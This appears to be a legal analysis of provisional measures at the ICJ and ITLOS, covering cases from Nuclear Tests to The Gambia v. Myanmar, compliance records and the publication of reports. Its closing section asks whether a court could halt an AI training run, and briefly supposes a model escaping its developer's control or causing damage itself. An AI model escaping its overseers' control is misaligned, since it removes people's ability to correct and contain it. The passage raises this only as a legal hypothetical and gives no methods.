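### How the chamber weighed the harm to Ghana

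The ICJ's five conditions do not include the harm an order would cause the respondent, though the ICJ may consider that harm when it chooses measures. The Special Chamber openly considered the losses an order would cause Ghana after finding that Côte d'Ivoire's rights were plausible and at risk, so those losses limited the remedy without raising the threshold.

A partial stop can be better than either a full suspension or none, as an example with invented figures shows. Suspending existing projects would do Ghana 10 units of harm if the area proves to be Ghana's, and continuing them would do Côte d'Ivoire 2 units of harm if the area proves to be Ivorian. The suspension then does more good than harm on average only if Côte d'Ivoire's chance of winning is above five in six. If a ban on new wells would instead do Ghana 1 unit of harm, and new wells would do Côte d'Ivoire 3, the ban does more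 good than harm on average whenever that chance is above one in four. A claim with an even chance would therefore justify the ban but not the suspension. The chamber gave no figures, but its order fits this pattern.

The comparison also partly addresses Judge Abraham's concern for respondents. He thought a court needed some reason to believe an activity was unlawful before stopping it, but a court can also protect a respondent by choosing a measure that would do limited damage if the claim later failed.

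The published report of the ITLOS case, *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire* (2024), dates the final judgment to 23 September 2017. The chamber drew a boundary close to the one Ghana had argued for, which left the TEN fields on Ghana's side. Ghana had therefore gone almost 29 months without new wells in an area that was mostly its own. The order Côte d'Ivoire had requested would also have halted Ghana's existing projects for that period.

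The order's drawback is that it favoured a respondent whose drilling was already well advanced. Every well Ghana drilled before April 2015 made a suspension more expensive and so less likely. A government that expects a lawsuit could therefore drill quickly to reduce the chance of a suspension. The chamber's environmental reasoning has a similar effect, because the risk of equipment deteriorating arises only after it has been installed.

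Ghana argued that Côte d'Ivoire had long known of Ghana's operations and acquiesced in them. If Côte d'Ivoire had let them grow without objecting, it was partly responsible for the problem. The Business Analyst's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015) quotes Judge ad hoc Mensah, whom Ghana had appointed, as writing that the order took Ghana's argument into account. If such an argument can count against an applicant, a state that wants a complete halt should ask for it early. But the ICJ told Argentina in *Pulp Mills* that it had come too soon, so an applicant may find the harm too distant at first and too costly to stop later.

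The chamber also did not explain why its reasoning about irreparable harm covered drilling but not production. Any oil that Ghana pumped out of the disputed area would be lost as permanently as the rock it drilled through. Perhaps the judges thought that money could compensate for lost oil but not for an altered seabed, though most governments would probably care more about the oil.

### Enrica Lexie: both sides have plausible rights

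On 15 February 2012 two Indian fishermen died when shots hit their boat about 20.5 nautical miles off India. India accused two Italian marines, Massimiliano Latorre and Salvatore Girone, who were guarding an Italian oil tanker, the *Enrica Lexie*. Italy claimed that only its own courts could try them and that they were immune from Indian jurisdiction because they were on official duty. In 2015 it asked ITLOS to order India to stop all measures against the marines and lift the restrictions on their movements, so that Girone could go home and Latorre, already in Italy on medical grounds, could stay there.

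Italy's lawyers closely followed the ICJ's list of requirements. According to McNair International's *Italy Seeks Provisional Measures Against India*, the requirements they set out included rights that were "at least plausible" and a link between those rights and the measures. In its order of 24 August, ITLOS (2015) accepted the plausibility requirement but applied it to both states. It said it did not need to deal with their competing claims, only to be satisfied that "the rights which Italy and India claim" were at least plausible. It found in a single sentence, without further reasons, that both states' rights met this standard.

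The finding about India affected the remedy because ITLOS held that it had to protect both states' rights, and that Italy's proposed measures would not preserve them equally. By fifteen votes to six, it ordered both states to suspend all court proceedings that might aggravate the dispute or undermine the arbitrators' decision, and not to begin new ones. It declined to order anything about the marines' freedom of movement because that touched on the merits. Italy had promised to send them back to India if the arbitrators required it, but India doubted that Italy would.

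The Enrica Lexie order is the clearest case of a tribunal considering whether the respondent's rights were plausible too, as Judge Greenwood had wanted the ICJ to do for Australia. ITLOS found both states' claims plausible but avoided a deadlock by looking for a measure that would keep either state from settling the matter in its own courts. India still gave up more, because it was the state that wanted to put the marines on trial.

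The order is weaker on urgency. India said that its courts had already halted the proceedings and that nothing would happen before the arbitrators could act. Although ITLOS noted that the Indian Supreme Court had stayed its proceedings, it still ordered a suspension. *Provisional Measures in the “Enrica Lexie” Case* observes that the tribunal made no express finding on urgency except in terms of prejudice to the parties' rights. In *MOX Plant*, by comparison, British promises about shipments had helped defeat Ireland's request.

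The arbitrators could reconsider matters on which ITLOS had not acted. Italy made a new request to them in December 2015, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The 'Enrica Lexie' Incident (Italy v. India)* records that they issued an order on 29 April 2016. The order led to Girone's return to Italy while the case continued.

### The Ukrainian naval vessels: a full release

On 25 November 2018 the Russian coast guard blocked three Ukrainian naval vessels that were trying to pass through the Kerch Strait, between the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. After about eight hours the vessels turned back. The coast guard chased them, fired on them and arrested the vessels and the 24 servicemen on board. Russia then charged the servicemen with illegally crossing its border. Ukraine asked ITLOS to order Russia to release the vessels and the servicemen and to suspend the prosecutions.

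Jurisdiction was the harder question, because both states had excluded disputes about military activities when they joined UNCLOS. Russia stayed away from the hearing but argued in a written memorandum that a clash between armed vessels was obviously military. ITLOS looked at what the vessels had been doing instead of what kind of vessels they were. It provisionally concluded that the incident was law enforcement, because the dispute had begun over rules of passage, the coast guard had used force against ships that were leaving, and Russia had treated the men as criminal suspects.

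In *Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019), ITLOS treated plausibility as the first step in assessing urgency. Ukraine claimed immunity for its vessels and their crews. ITLOS found that two of the ships appeared to be warships and the third a government ship in non-commercial service, and UNCLOS protects both kinds of ship from the jurisdiction of other states. It was less sure about the crews, whose immunity "may require further scrutiny", but considered their immunity plausible too.

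ITLOS found the risk of irreparable prejudice "real and ongoing". It reasoned that interfering with a warship's immunity could seriously harm a state's dignity and sovereignty and undermine its national security, and that the servicemen's detention raised humanitarian concerns. By nineteen votes to one, it ordered Russia to release the vessels and the servicemen immediately. It saw no need to suspend the prosecutions, and it told both states not to aggravate the dispute.

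Russia had objected that releasing the ships and men would prevent it from ever exercising the rights it claimed over them and would give Ukraine what it wanted from the final decision. ITLOS recorded the objection without answering it directly. It also cited *Enrica Lexie* for the plausibility test but examined only Ukraine's rights, although Russia had as much at stake as India did in 2015.

The difference is probably due to how strong the claims looked. UNCLOS expressly gives warships complete immunity, but it does not specify what immunity marines have aboard a merchant ship, where the Italian marines had been. If so, ITLOS considered the merits to some extent when it chose its measures, even though it said it need only decide whether rights were plausible. It could have been more open by saying that a nearly complete remedy requires a strong claim.

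### Seabed mining in 2026: due process and an unwelcome freeze

The test also applies when the applicant is a company. In June 2026 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a seabed-mining company, sued the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The Authority had named NORI as a contractor that might not be complying with its obligations. NORI said the Authority had not disclosed its legal basis or evidence, or given NORI a chance to respond. It asked ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the Authority's inquiry. Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd, which shares NORI's parent company, TMC, brought a parallel case.

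A broadly worded interim direction can block steps the applicant wants as well as those it opposes, as happened to NORI. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) recounts that on 29 June, before the hearing, the chamber's president called on all parties to avoid anything that might hinder a later order. NORI had asked for such a direction, but the Authority responded by suspending its work on NORI's application to extend its exploration contract. Two days later NORI asked for clarification and for urgent confirmation of its contract's future status.

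The chamber ruled on 18 July. According to Ocean Mining Intel's *ITLOS Orders ISA to Respect Due Process Rights of TMC Subsidiaries*, which relays TMC's account, the chamber unanimously found that the two companies had plausible rights to due process and fair treatment and that these rights faced a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice. The first measure, reproduced in Transnational Dispute Management's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026), required the Authority to follow its legal framework, including due process, in the inquiry and the extension procedure. The chamber also ordered the Authority to clarify its procedures or give NORI the relevant information about them.

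The wording implies that the inquiry would go on. As in *MOX Plant*, the chamber protected a right to information and fair procedure but let the disputed activity continue. A plausible claim is enough to justify such a measure easily, because the Authority had no lawful interest in denying due process.

### How the ITLOS test compares with the ICJ's

ITLOS took its wording from the ICJ, and both now require the claimed rights to be "at least plausible". In practice, the ITLOS test has been easier to satisfy. ITLOS found the claimed rights plausible in all of these cases from 2015 onwards, usually with little discussion. Its findings for Côte d'Ivoire and Ukraine fit the factual reading of plausibility, since it looked for some basis for Côte d'Ivoire's claim to the area and checked what kind of ships Ukraine's were. It did not consider whether Ghana or Russia had broken the law when it assessed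 plausibility.

The subject matter explains some of this leniency. Rights over a seabed or a warship do not depend on anyone's intent, which was the weak point of Ukraine's 2017 terrorist-financing claim at the ICJ. ITLOS has not yet had to decide whether an applicant needs evidence of intent, so its record does not show that it would be more lenient than the ICJ in a case about a state of mind.

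Timing can make the ITLOS test harder to meet. Before an Annex VII tribunal is formed, the period for assessing urgency may be only a few months, compared with years at the ICJ. Ireland's request failed because of this shorter period. Côte d'Ivoire could rely on any drilling Ghana might do before the judgment, because its case was already before the chamber that would decide it.

It is unclear how plausibility applies when a state asks for measures to protect the marine environment itself. The test concerns the parties' rights, so a state that relied only on danger to the sea might not have to meet the test. Côte d'Ivoire's environmental argument failed because its evidence of danger was too weak, which suggests that the main obstacle to such a request would be proving harm.

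## How fast orders come, how long they last and whether states obey

The ICJ and ITLOS usually rule on a request for provisional measures within three months and on incomplete evidence, but their orders can bind a respondent for years. Many respondents do not obey, and the courts cannot force them to.

### From request to final decision

| Case | Request | Order | Days | End of the order | Time in force |
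|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear Tests* | 9 May 1973 | 22 June 1973 | 44 | 20 December 1974 | 18 months |
| *Bosnia v. Serbia* | 20 March 1993 | 8 April 1993 | 19 | 26 February 2007 | Almost 14 years |
| *Southern Bluefin Tuna* | 30 July 1999 | 27 August 1999 | 28 | 4 August 2000 | 11 months |
| *Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* | 27 February 2015 | 25 April 2015 | 57 | 23 September 2017 | 29 months |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2017) | 16 January 2017 | 19 April 2017 | 93 | 31 January 2024 | 6 years 9 months |
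| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 | 19 November 2026 | Almost 6 years 10 months |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2022) | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 | Lost its basis on 2 February 2024 | 22 months |
| *South Africa v. Israel* | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 | Still in force | Over 34 months |

The Court can act much faster when it has to. Germany filed the *LaGrand* case on 2 March 1999, and the Court made its order the next day without a hearing. In 2022 Russia stayed away from the hearing on Ukraine's request, so the hearing took only one day. The Court decided South Africa's third request, about Rafah, in 14 days.

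The president of the ICJ can also ask the parties not to do anything in the meantime that would make a later order ineffective. The president sent Russia such a message on 1 March 2022, three days after Ukraine filed its case. The president of ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber did much the same for the mining company NORI in 2026.

These figures leave out the time before the request, which is often longer. Myanmar's army began its largest attacks on the Rohingya in August 2017, more than two years before The Gambia went to court, and the judges then took 73 days to issue an order.

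The long wait comes after the order. In The Gambia's case, according to the case history published by the IIMM, the Court took two and a half years to confirm its jurisdiction. Written arguments took almost as long again, partly because Myanmar twice got extra time. The parties then waited about a year for the hearings, and the judges took almost ten months to reach a decision.

How long an order lasts matters most when the order restricts conduct that may be lawful, and a respondent cannot get the measures lifted merely because the case is slow.

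### How often do states obey?

The best-known figure is that states disobey about half of the ICJ's orders. Sabeeh Khayyat gives a version of it in Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), putting "substantive" non-compliance at around 50 per cent of cases since 2001. Khayyat puts compliance with orders to file a report at 100 per cent. The piece does not say how many orders either figure covers or how compliance was judged, so the 50 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate.

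How researchers measure compliance matters because many states obey in part or late. After ITLOS ordered the immediate release of the Ukrainian servicemen and their vessels in May 2019, Russia released the men in a prisoner exchange that September and returned the vessels in November. One researcher could count this as compliance and another as a breach lasting months.

The perfect record on reporting is also weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because writing a report takes a government very little effort and the Court does not always require one. The Court refused Ukraine's request for reports in 2022, so the record does not include Russia's conduct after that order.

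Three of the cases in the table show how little an order may achieve against a determined government. After the 1973 order, France held two more series of atmospheric tests, in July and August 1973 and from June to September 1974. Australia told the Court that it had recorded fallout from them on its territory. At the time, France could still argue that such orders were not binding. *LaGrand* later ruled out that argument, but Russia was still fighting in Ukraine almost two years after the Court had told it to suspend its operations.

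The record on Gaza is more disputed, because the Court has not yet ruled on whether Israel obeyed. Two months after ordering Israel to enable humanitarian aid, the Court found that famine was setting in. Israel kept fighting in Rafah after the order of May 2024, and whether this breached the order depends on how one reads its Rafah clause. The Rafah crossing, which Israel had to keep open for aid, stayed shut for months while Israel and Egypt blamed each other. From March 2025, Israel let no aid into Gaza for about eleven weeks. It said that enough food had entered during the preceding ceasefire and that Hamas was taking supplies, but a complete stop is very hard to reconcile with an order to ensure aid "at scale".

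On 25 August 2026, South Africa gave the Court a dossier on Israel's alleged non-compliance, according to the Palestinian news agency WAFA's report *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026). South Africa used a procedure in the Court's internal rules under which judges examine what the parties send them about provisional measures. Israel denies that it has breached the orders.

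The orders may still have had some effect. France announced in 1974 that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and aid to Gaza might have been even scarcer without the Court's involvement. A compliance rate cannot show whether an order made a difference, because it does not measure what the state would have done without one. A state may have already planned to do what the order required, or may have held back a little even while disobeying it.

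### The ban on the Mejlis

When the Court does rule on compliance, it decides whether a state obeyed the order separately from whether it breached the treaty. The two findings can differ widely, as they did in the judgment of 31 January 2024 in Ukraine's case about Crimea. Besides the measure on the Mejlis, the 2017 order had required Russia to keep education in Ukrainian available in Crimea, and both states to avoid aggravating the dispute.

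The ban on the Mejlis breached the order but not the treaty. It seemed to the Court that Russia had imposed the ban because of the political activities of some Mejlis leaders, but the order had required Russia to suspend it until the case ended, whatever the final decision.

On education, by contrast, the Court found that Russia had violated the treaty against racial discrimination but had not breached the provisional measure. The way Russia ran Crimea's schools violated the treaty because teaching in Ukrainian had collapsed after 2014. The measure, however, only required such teaching to remain available, and a few hundred children were still receiving it.

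The Court also found a breach of the measure against aggravating the dispute, because Russia had recognised two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as states and then invaded. The Court declared the breaches of the order but awarded Ukraine no compensation for them.

The Mejlis finding is harsh on a respondent that turns out to be right about the law. Letting a state escape responsibility by winning on the merits would be worse, because every respondent confident of winning would have a reason to ignore its order. The rights at stake might then be gone before the Court decided whether that confidence was justified.

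### Part VIII of the Myanmar judgment

The Court made a similar check at the end of *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). In Part VIII of the judgment (paragraphs 627 to 645), it examined the first three measures of the 2020 order one at a time. The operative clause, which lists the Court's formal decisions, records one breach.

| Measure | Paragraphs | Result in the operative clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya | 630–633 | No finding of a breach |
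| 2. Ensure that the military and armed groups under its influence do not commit genocide | 634–637 | No finding of a breach |
| 3. Prevent the destruction of evidence and preserve it | 638–642 | Breached, by eleven votes to four |
| 4. Report to the Court regularly | No separate heading | No finding of a breach |
| Remedies | 644–645 | No separate compensation for breaching the order |

The finding that Myanmar breached the third measure rests on its actions in 2020 and 2021. In May 2020, about four months after the order and the month its first report was due, Myanmar burned and destroyed the remnants of at least five Rohingya villages. In 2021 it built at least one government base on the site of another village. Judge Tomka and Judge ad hoc Kress voted for this finding, although both had joined the dissent on genocide. The two positions are compatible, because a judge can doubt a government's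 intent and still be sure that it destroyed the remains of a village it had been told to leave alone.

The destruction could also have affected the main case. In January 2026 one of The Gambia's lawyers accused the military of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing, according to The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026). She called the usual figure of 10,000 deaths conservative and said some experts' projections were more than twice as high. Nobody can now examine those five sites as they were when the Court made its order, so the measure on evidence protected both the Rohingya and the Court's ability to decide the case.

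The court made no finding on the first two measures, although Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Myanmar critical hearings in Rohingya genocide case*, reported that it and others had documented continuing grave abuses against the Rohingya still in Myanmar. These measures used the convention's definition of genocide, so to show a breach, The Gambia would probably have had to prove genocidal acts after January 2020, committed with the intent that the definition requires. The judgment's finding of genocide could not prove such a breach because it concerned earlier events.

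The compliance rate therefore depends on how compliance is counted. If a state obeys an order only by carrying out every measure in it, both orders were disobeyed, the 2017 order by Russia and the 2020 order by Myanmar. If each measure counts separately, the Court found breaches of three measures out of seven. Both counts are accurate, but they leave out that the measures Myanmar was not found to have breached were the ones meant to keep people alive.

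### What a breach costs the state that commits it

The Gambia asked for restitution and compensation for breaches of the first three measures, separately from its genocide claims. Before the judgment, Verfassungsblog's *Remedies as the Real Test in The Gambia v Myanmar* (2026) argued that this request forced the Court to consider whether binding but weakly enforced measures mean much unless a breach has consequences of its own, a question the Court usually avoids. Myanmar asked the Court to reject the request entirely.

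The Court ordered Myanmar to compensate the Rohingya for violating the convention. It seems to have awarded nothing for the breach of its provisional measures order beyond a finding that the breach occurred. This is consistent with its past practice. In 2007 it found that Serbia had disobeyed its 1993 orders, but it refused Bosnia's request for symbolic compensation and treated the declaration of breach as a sufficient remedy.

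Disobeying provisional measures can still count against a state at the remedies stage. The Court has generally presumed that a state will not repeat conduct once the judges have declared it unlawful, so it seldom orders guarantees of non-repetition. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), the Court had in practice set that presumption aside only where a respondent openly defied it by consistently violating its provisional measures. In Myanmar's case the Court ordered guarantees without mentioning the presumption. It relied on the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denial that any harm had occurred, so a state may now lose the benefit of the presumption for other reasons too.

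Myanmar's reaction suggests that stronger remedies would not have made much difference. On 25 November 2026 its president, Min Aung Hlaing, said that the country would act responsibly but "would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate" (Reuters' *Myanmar Says It Will Not Fully Comply With ICJ Genocide Orders* (2026)). He did not say which requirements he meant. He has a personal interest in the matter, because the judgment requires Myanmar to investigate everyone reasonably suspected of genocide in the 2017 operations, and he commanded the army at the time.

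Some of the remedies are also partly outside the Myanmar government's control. AFP's *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling* (2026) reports that the Arakan Army, an armed group fighting the military, now holds most of Rakhine State. The government could change its citizenship law or prosecute its officers immediately, but it could not bring refugees back to villages it does not hold.

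The UN Charter lets a state take a breach of an ICJ judgment to the Security Council. Any of the five permanent members can veto action there, and one of them, China, has already accused the Court of overreach in this case. The procedure may not cover provisional measures, since the Charter refers only to judgments. The Court notifies the Council of the measures it orders, but the Council has no duty to act on them.

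### Publishing the reports

The Court has tried to increase the pressure on states by making their reports public. Article 78 of its 1978 Rules allowed it to ask the parties how they were implementing provisional measures. Before 2026, it had published such reports only in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* cases against Iceland, in 1975.

On 17 December 2025 the Court announced a new Article 78, in force since 2 February 2026. Its first paragraph expressly allows the Court to require reports by a set date, which it had already been doing for years. The main change is in the second paragraph. Once the Court has asked for a report, it must consult the parties and then publish all or part of the report "as soon as possible", unless a party objects and the Court decides otherwise.

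The Court published all twelve of Myanmar's reports before the new rule took effect. They appeared on 12 January 2026, the first day of the final hearings in The Gambia's case, and ran to almost 1,600 pages. The Court also published The Gambia's observations on each report. The order had required one report after four months and another every six months, so twelve were due by then. So Myanmar had met its duty to report throughout the period in which it destroyed evidence.

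If the Court had published the first report in 2020, other people could have compared Myanmar's account with the state of the villages while the destruction was still recent. By 2026, publication mostly helped historians and lawyers. ITLOS has been quicker, and in some recent cases it has put the parties' reports on its website immediately.

The reform's effect will depend on whether the Court publishes reports when a respondent objects. Neither side objected in January. Völkerrechtsblog notes that the Court has never published written pleadings against a party's express objection, although a similar rule allows it to. If the judges are as deferential about reports, the governments with the most to hide will be able to keep theirs secret. In most cases, it would be better to redact sensitive parts, such as details about victims, than to withhold the whole report.

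Publicity could also make the reports worse. A government that expects the public to read its report may use it to argue its case, or may decide not to file one, which would end the perfect record of reporting. The new article does not expressly give the other party a right to reply, so a misleading report might go unanswered for some time. These risks seem worth taking, because a secret report informs no one outside the Court.

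### Who pays if the order was unwarranted?

A provisional order can prove unwarranted if the court later finds that it lacks jurisdiction or if the applicant loses on the merits. In many national systems the applicant carries some of that risk. English courts, for example, normally grant an interim injunction only if the applicant promises to compensate the other side if the injunction proves to have been wrong. American federal courts usually require the applicant to provide a sum of money as security.

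The ICJ does not make a state that requests provisional measures undertake to pay for the resulting losses if it later loses the case, and neither its Statute nor its Rules require such an undertaking. In 1991, Finland asked the Court to stop Denmark building a bridge across the Great Belt, a strait that Finnish shipyards used to deliver drilling rigs. Denmark asked the Court to require this undertaking from Finland if it granted any measures. The Court refused the measures for lack of urgency, so it never ruled on Denmark's request.

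Without an undertaking, a respondent has little basis for claiming compensation, which between states normally requires a breach of international law. Asking a court for measures in good faith is not a breach. The respondent usually cannot recover its legal costs either, since each side pays its own unless the Court decides otherwise.

Whoever suffers a loss because of an order therefore bears it. Japan received no compensation after eleven months under the tuna order, and Ghana received none after 29 months without new wells. Fishing and oil companies, which were not parties to the cases, will also have borne some of the loss.

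ITLOS has come closer to protecting respondents. In 2013 it ordered Russia to release the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship flying the Dutch flag, but only once the Netherlands had posted a bond of 3.6 million euros. The bond secured claims Russia might have against the ship and its crew, and did not cover losses caused by the order itself. Still, the order shows that a tribunal can attach a financial condition to provisional measures.

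A general rule requiring undertakings might force a poor country threatened by a rich one to give up its request. The Gambia, which was suing in the interest of the Rohingya, could hardly have promised to cover a larger state's losses. Also, some failed claims leave the respondent with no loss that deserves compensation. Ukraine's claim against the invasion failed in 2024, but the UN Charter's ban on the use of force applied to Russia all along.

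An undertaking is easier to justify where the dispute is commercial, the respondent's conduct may well be lawful and the proceedings will be slow. An order that costs the respondent a million dollars a day would cost about $340 million over eleven months, and almost $2.5 billion if it lasted as long as the order against Myanmar. The judges would have applied the same plausibility test in both cases, and could not have known when they made the order how much it would cost.

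### What became of the orders

Whether a state obeys an order is a poor predictor of whether the underlying claim succeeds. Ghana obeyed its order and largely won the case, while Russia disobeyed its order on the Mejlis and later won on that point.

| Order | Main requirement | Did the respondent obey? | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear Tests* (1973) | Avoid tests that deposit fallout on Australia | No, France tested in 1973 and 1974 | No ruling on legality, because France promised to stop |
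| *Bosnia v. Serbia* (1993) | Prevent genocide | No, the Court found a breach | Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide, but not for committing it |
| *LaGrand* (1999) | Take all measures to prevent an execution | No, the Court found a breach | The United States had violated Germany's consular rights |
| *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999) | Keep to the last agreed catches | No ruling | No jurisdiction, order revoked |
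| *Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2015) | No new drilling | Yes, the chamber found no breach | Boundary close to Ghana's line |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2017) | Suspend limits on the Mejlis, keep Ukrainian-language education available | In part, with two breaches found | Ban not proved to be racial discrimination, but Russia violated the treaty over schooling |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020) | Prevent genocide, preserve evidence | Breach found over evidence only | Genocide proved, by nine votes to six |
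| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2022) | Suspend military operations | No | Claim against the invasion rejected in 2024, the rest pending |
| *South Africa v. Israel* (2024) | Prevent genocidal acts, enable aid, halt the Rafah offensive | Disputed, no ruling yet | Pending |

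## Could an existing court order a pause in AI training?

Suppose a company is about to begin a four-month training run, the computing process that produces an AI model. Another country's government fears that the model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon, so it asks the ICJ to order the state hosting the run to stop it. The request would fail on the first condition, jurisdiction, if the host were the United States or China, where most of the leading developers work. A request against one of a few other states could meet that condition and perhaps plausibility too, but the applicant would struggle to show that this particular run created a real and imminent risk.

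Legal scholars seem to have written almost nothing about provisional measures against AI development. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) comes closest, arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. It points to a gap in the literature even on that broader question.

### Which states could an applicant sue?

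An applicant that relies on the general duties of states rather than a particular treaty normally needs both sides to have made optional clause declarations. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists the states that have made one. The table adds whether each state is a party to UNCLOS, which might also give a court jurisdiction.

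| State | Optional clause declaration | Party to UNCLOS |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended | No |
| China | None | Yes |
| France | Ended | Yes |
| Israel | Ended | No |
| South Korea | None | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | None | No |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Japan, India | In force, with exceptions | Yes |

A later list in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, still includes the United Kingdom but not the United States. A government that expects more lawsuits can withdraw its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United States did so in the 1980s, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it, and France did so in January 1974, about six months after the order in *Nuclear Tests*.

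Canada's declaration of August 2023 shows how hard it would be to stop a training run even in a state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction. The declaration excludes disputes with other Commonwealth governments, so Australia and Barbados could not sue Canada under it. Costa Rica could, because its own declaration covers all legal disputes. But it would have to notify Canada of the dispute and its intention to sue at least six months before filing, and the four-month run would be over by then. A state with no declaration would have to make one and wait twelve months before filing.

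Canada has also reserved the right to add exceptions with immediate effect. It could use the six months to exclude disputes about AI, and Costa Rica would then have no case to file. The British declaration has a similar notice rule. An applicant could partly avoid the timing problem by complaining about the respondent's general failure to regulate large training runs, then asking the Court to stop whichever run was under way when the case began.

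The ICJ can also hear a case if the respondent accepts its jurisdiction after the applicant has filed, but a government that considered the run lawful would have little reason to accept. Without consent, the case would probably end as quickly as Sudan's did against the UAE. Shrivastava (2025), in *Removing Sudan v UAE from the ICJ's General List*, notes that observers widely considered the finding on jurisdiction predictable.

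### Does any treaty fit?

A compromissory clause would let the applicant do without declarations, but none of the obvious treaties has one that fits.

- The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, was the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. According to Druzin and colleagues, it does not specifically address existential risk. It also leaves its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.
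- The Biological Weapons Convention directs complaints to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.
- The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life but does not send disputes to the ICJ.
- The Genocide Convention does, but it requires an intent to destroy a group, which a company training a model does not have. China and the United States also entered reservations to Article IX.

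The law of the sea looks more promising at first, because China is a party to UNCLOS and has accepted compulsory settlement of most disputes about it. UNCLOS also covers pollution from land. As the Pacific news service PINA reported, the ICJ has confirmed that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, and data centres powered by fossil fuels produce them.

An emissions claim would not address the applicant's main fear, which is that a model will escape its developer's control. Suppose a training run draws one gigawatt for 100 days from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. It would emit just under a million tonnes, roughly one part in 40,000 of the world's annual total. A tribunal would have trouble calling that share urgent, and the company could answer the complaint by switching to nuclear power and continuing the run. A model's escape is not pollution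 in any ordinary sense. Using UNCLOS to prevent it would invite Polzin's criticism of the Gaza orders, that the judges were stretching one treaty to cover a different danger.

### The duty to prevent significant harm

If Costa Rica got its case against Canada before the Court, it could rely on customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Its best argument would rest on the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, which the ICJ described in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Although advisory opinions do not bind states, the customary duties this one describes do.

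The duty arose from fairly local disputes. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration of 1941, the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. In *Corfu Channel* in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the ICJ stated a more general rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Later decisions applied this rule to the environment, and in 2025 the Court held that the duty extends to global problems such as climate change.

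A state does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs. It has to act with due diligence, which according to the climate opinion includes:

- passing laws and setting up procedures to regulate risky activities, and enforcing them;
- actively seeking the scientific information needed to judge how likely and how serious the harm is;
- assessing the risks of planned activities that may cause significant harm across borders;
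- notifying and consulting other states where that is necessary to decide how to prevent the harm.

The standard becomes stricter as the harm becomes more likely or more serious. The duty therefore includes a sliding scale, which the Court has never written into its test for irreparable harm.

Precaution is also part of due diligence. The Court agreed with ITLOS that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This would help an applicant even at the merits stage, where it would have to prove that there were plausible indications of danger and that the respondent had ignored them, but not that the training run was dangerous. As with the duty to prevent genocide after the Myanmar judgment, the evidence that made the claim plausible would be close to the evidence needed to win.

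### How a state answers for a private company

A company's conduct does not normally count as conduct of the state, and some governments argued in the climate proceedings that they were therefore not responsible for private emissions. The Court answered that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so the question of attributing the company's acts to the state "does not arise".

The applicant would therefore complain about what the government had not done. If the government had licensed the run, inspected the laboratory and required an outside assessment, it would probably have met its duty, even if the model later caused a disaster. If it had no rules on large training runs, it might be in breach before anyone was hurt. The Court said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". Proof of damage matters only when the applicant claims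 reparation.

A state could still be responsible if a criminal or the model itself had done the damage. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the approaching ships.

An order could be modelled on the one made against Ghana in 2015, which Ghana had to impose on its oil companies. A state ordered to suspend a training run would have to use whatever powers it had to make the developer comply.

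### Does the duty extend to AI?

The argument for extending the duty to prevent cross-border harm to AI starts from *Corfu Channel*, which was not an environmental case. Most of the states and organisations that took part in the climate proceedings argued that the duty covered the climate because the principle in *Corfu Channel* is general. If pollution is only one application of that principle, it could also apply to other dangerous activities. In its 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, the UN International Law Commission also counted a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as a risk that states must address. Many researchers describe the danger from AI in similar terms.

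Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law covering any existential risk, and that the right to life therefore requires states to regulate AI. The ICJ gave precaution a narrower role in 2025, when it said that the precautionary approach, "where applicable", guides states in deciding how much diligence an existing duty requires. On that view, precaution can make an existing duty stricter but cannot create a duty to regulate AI.

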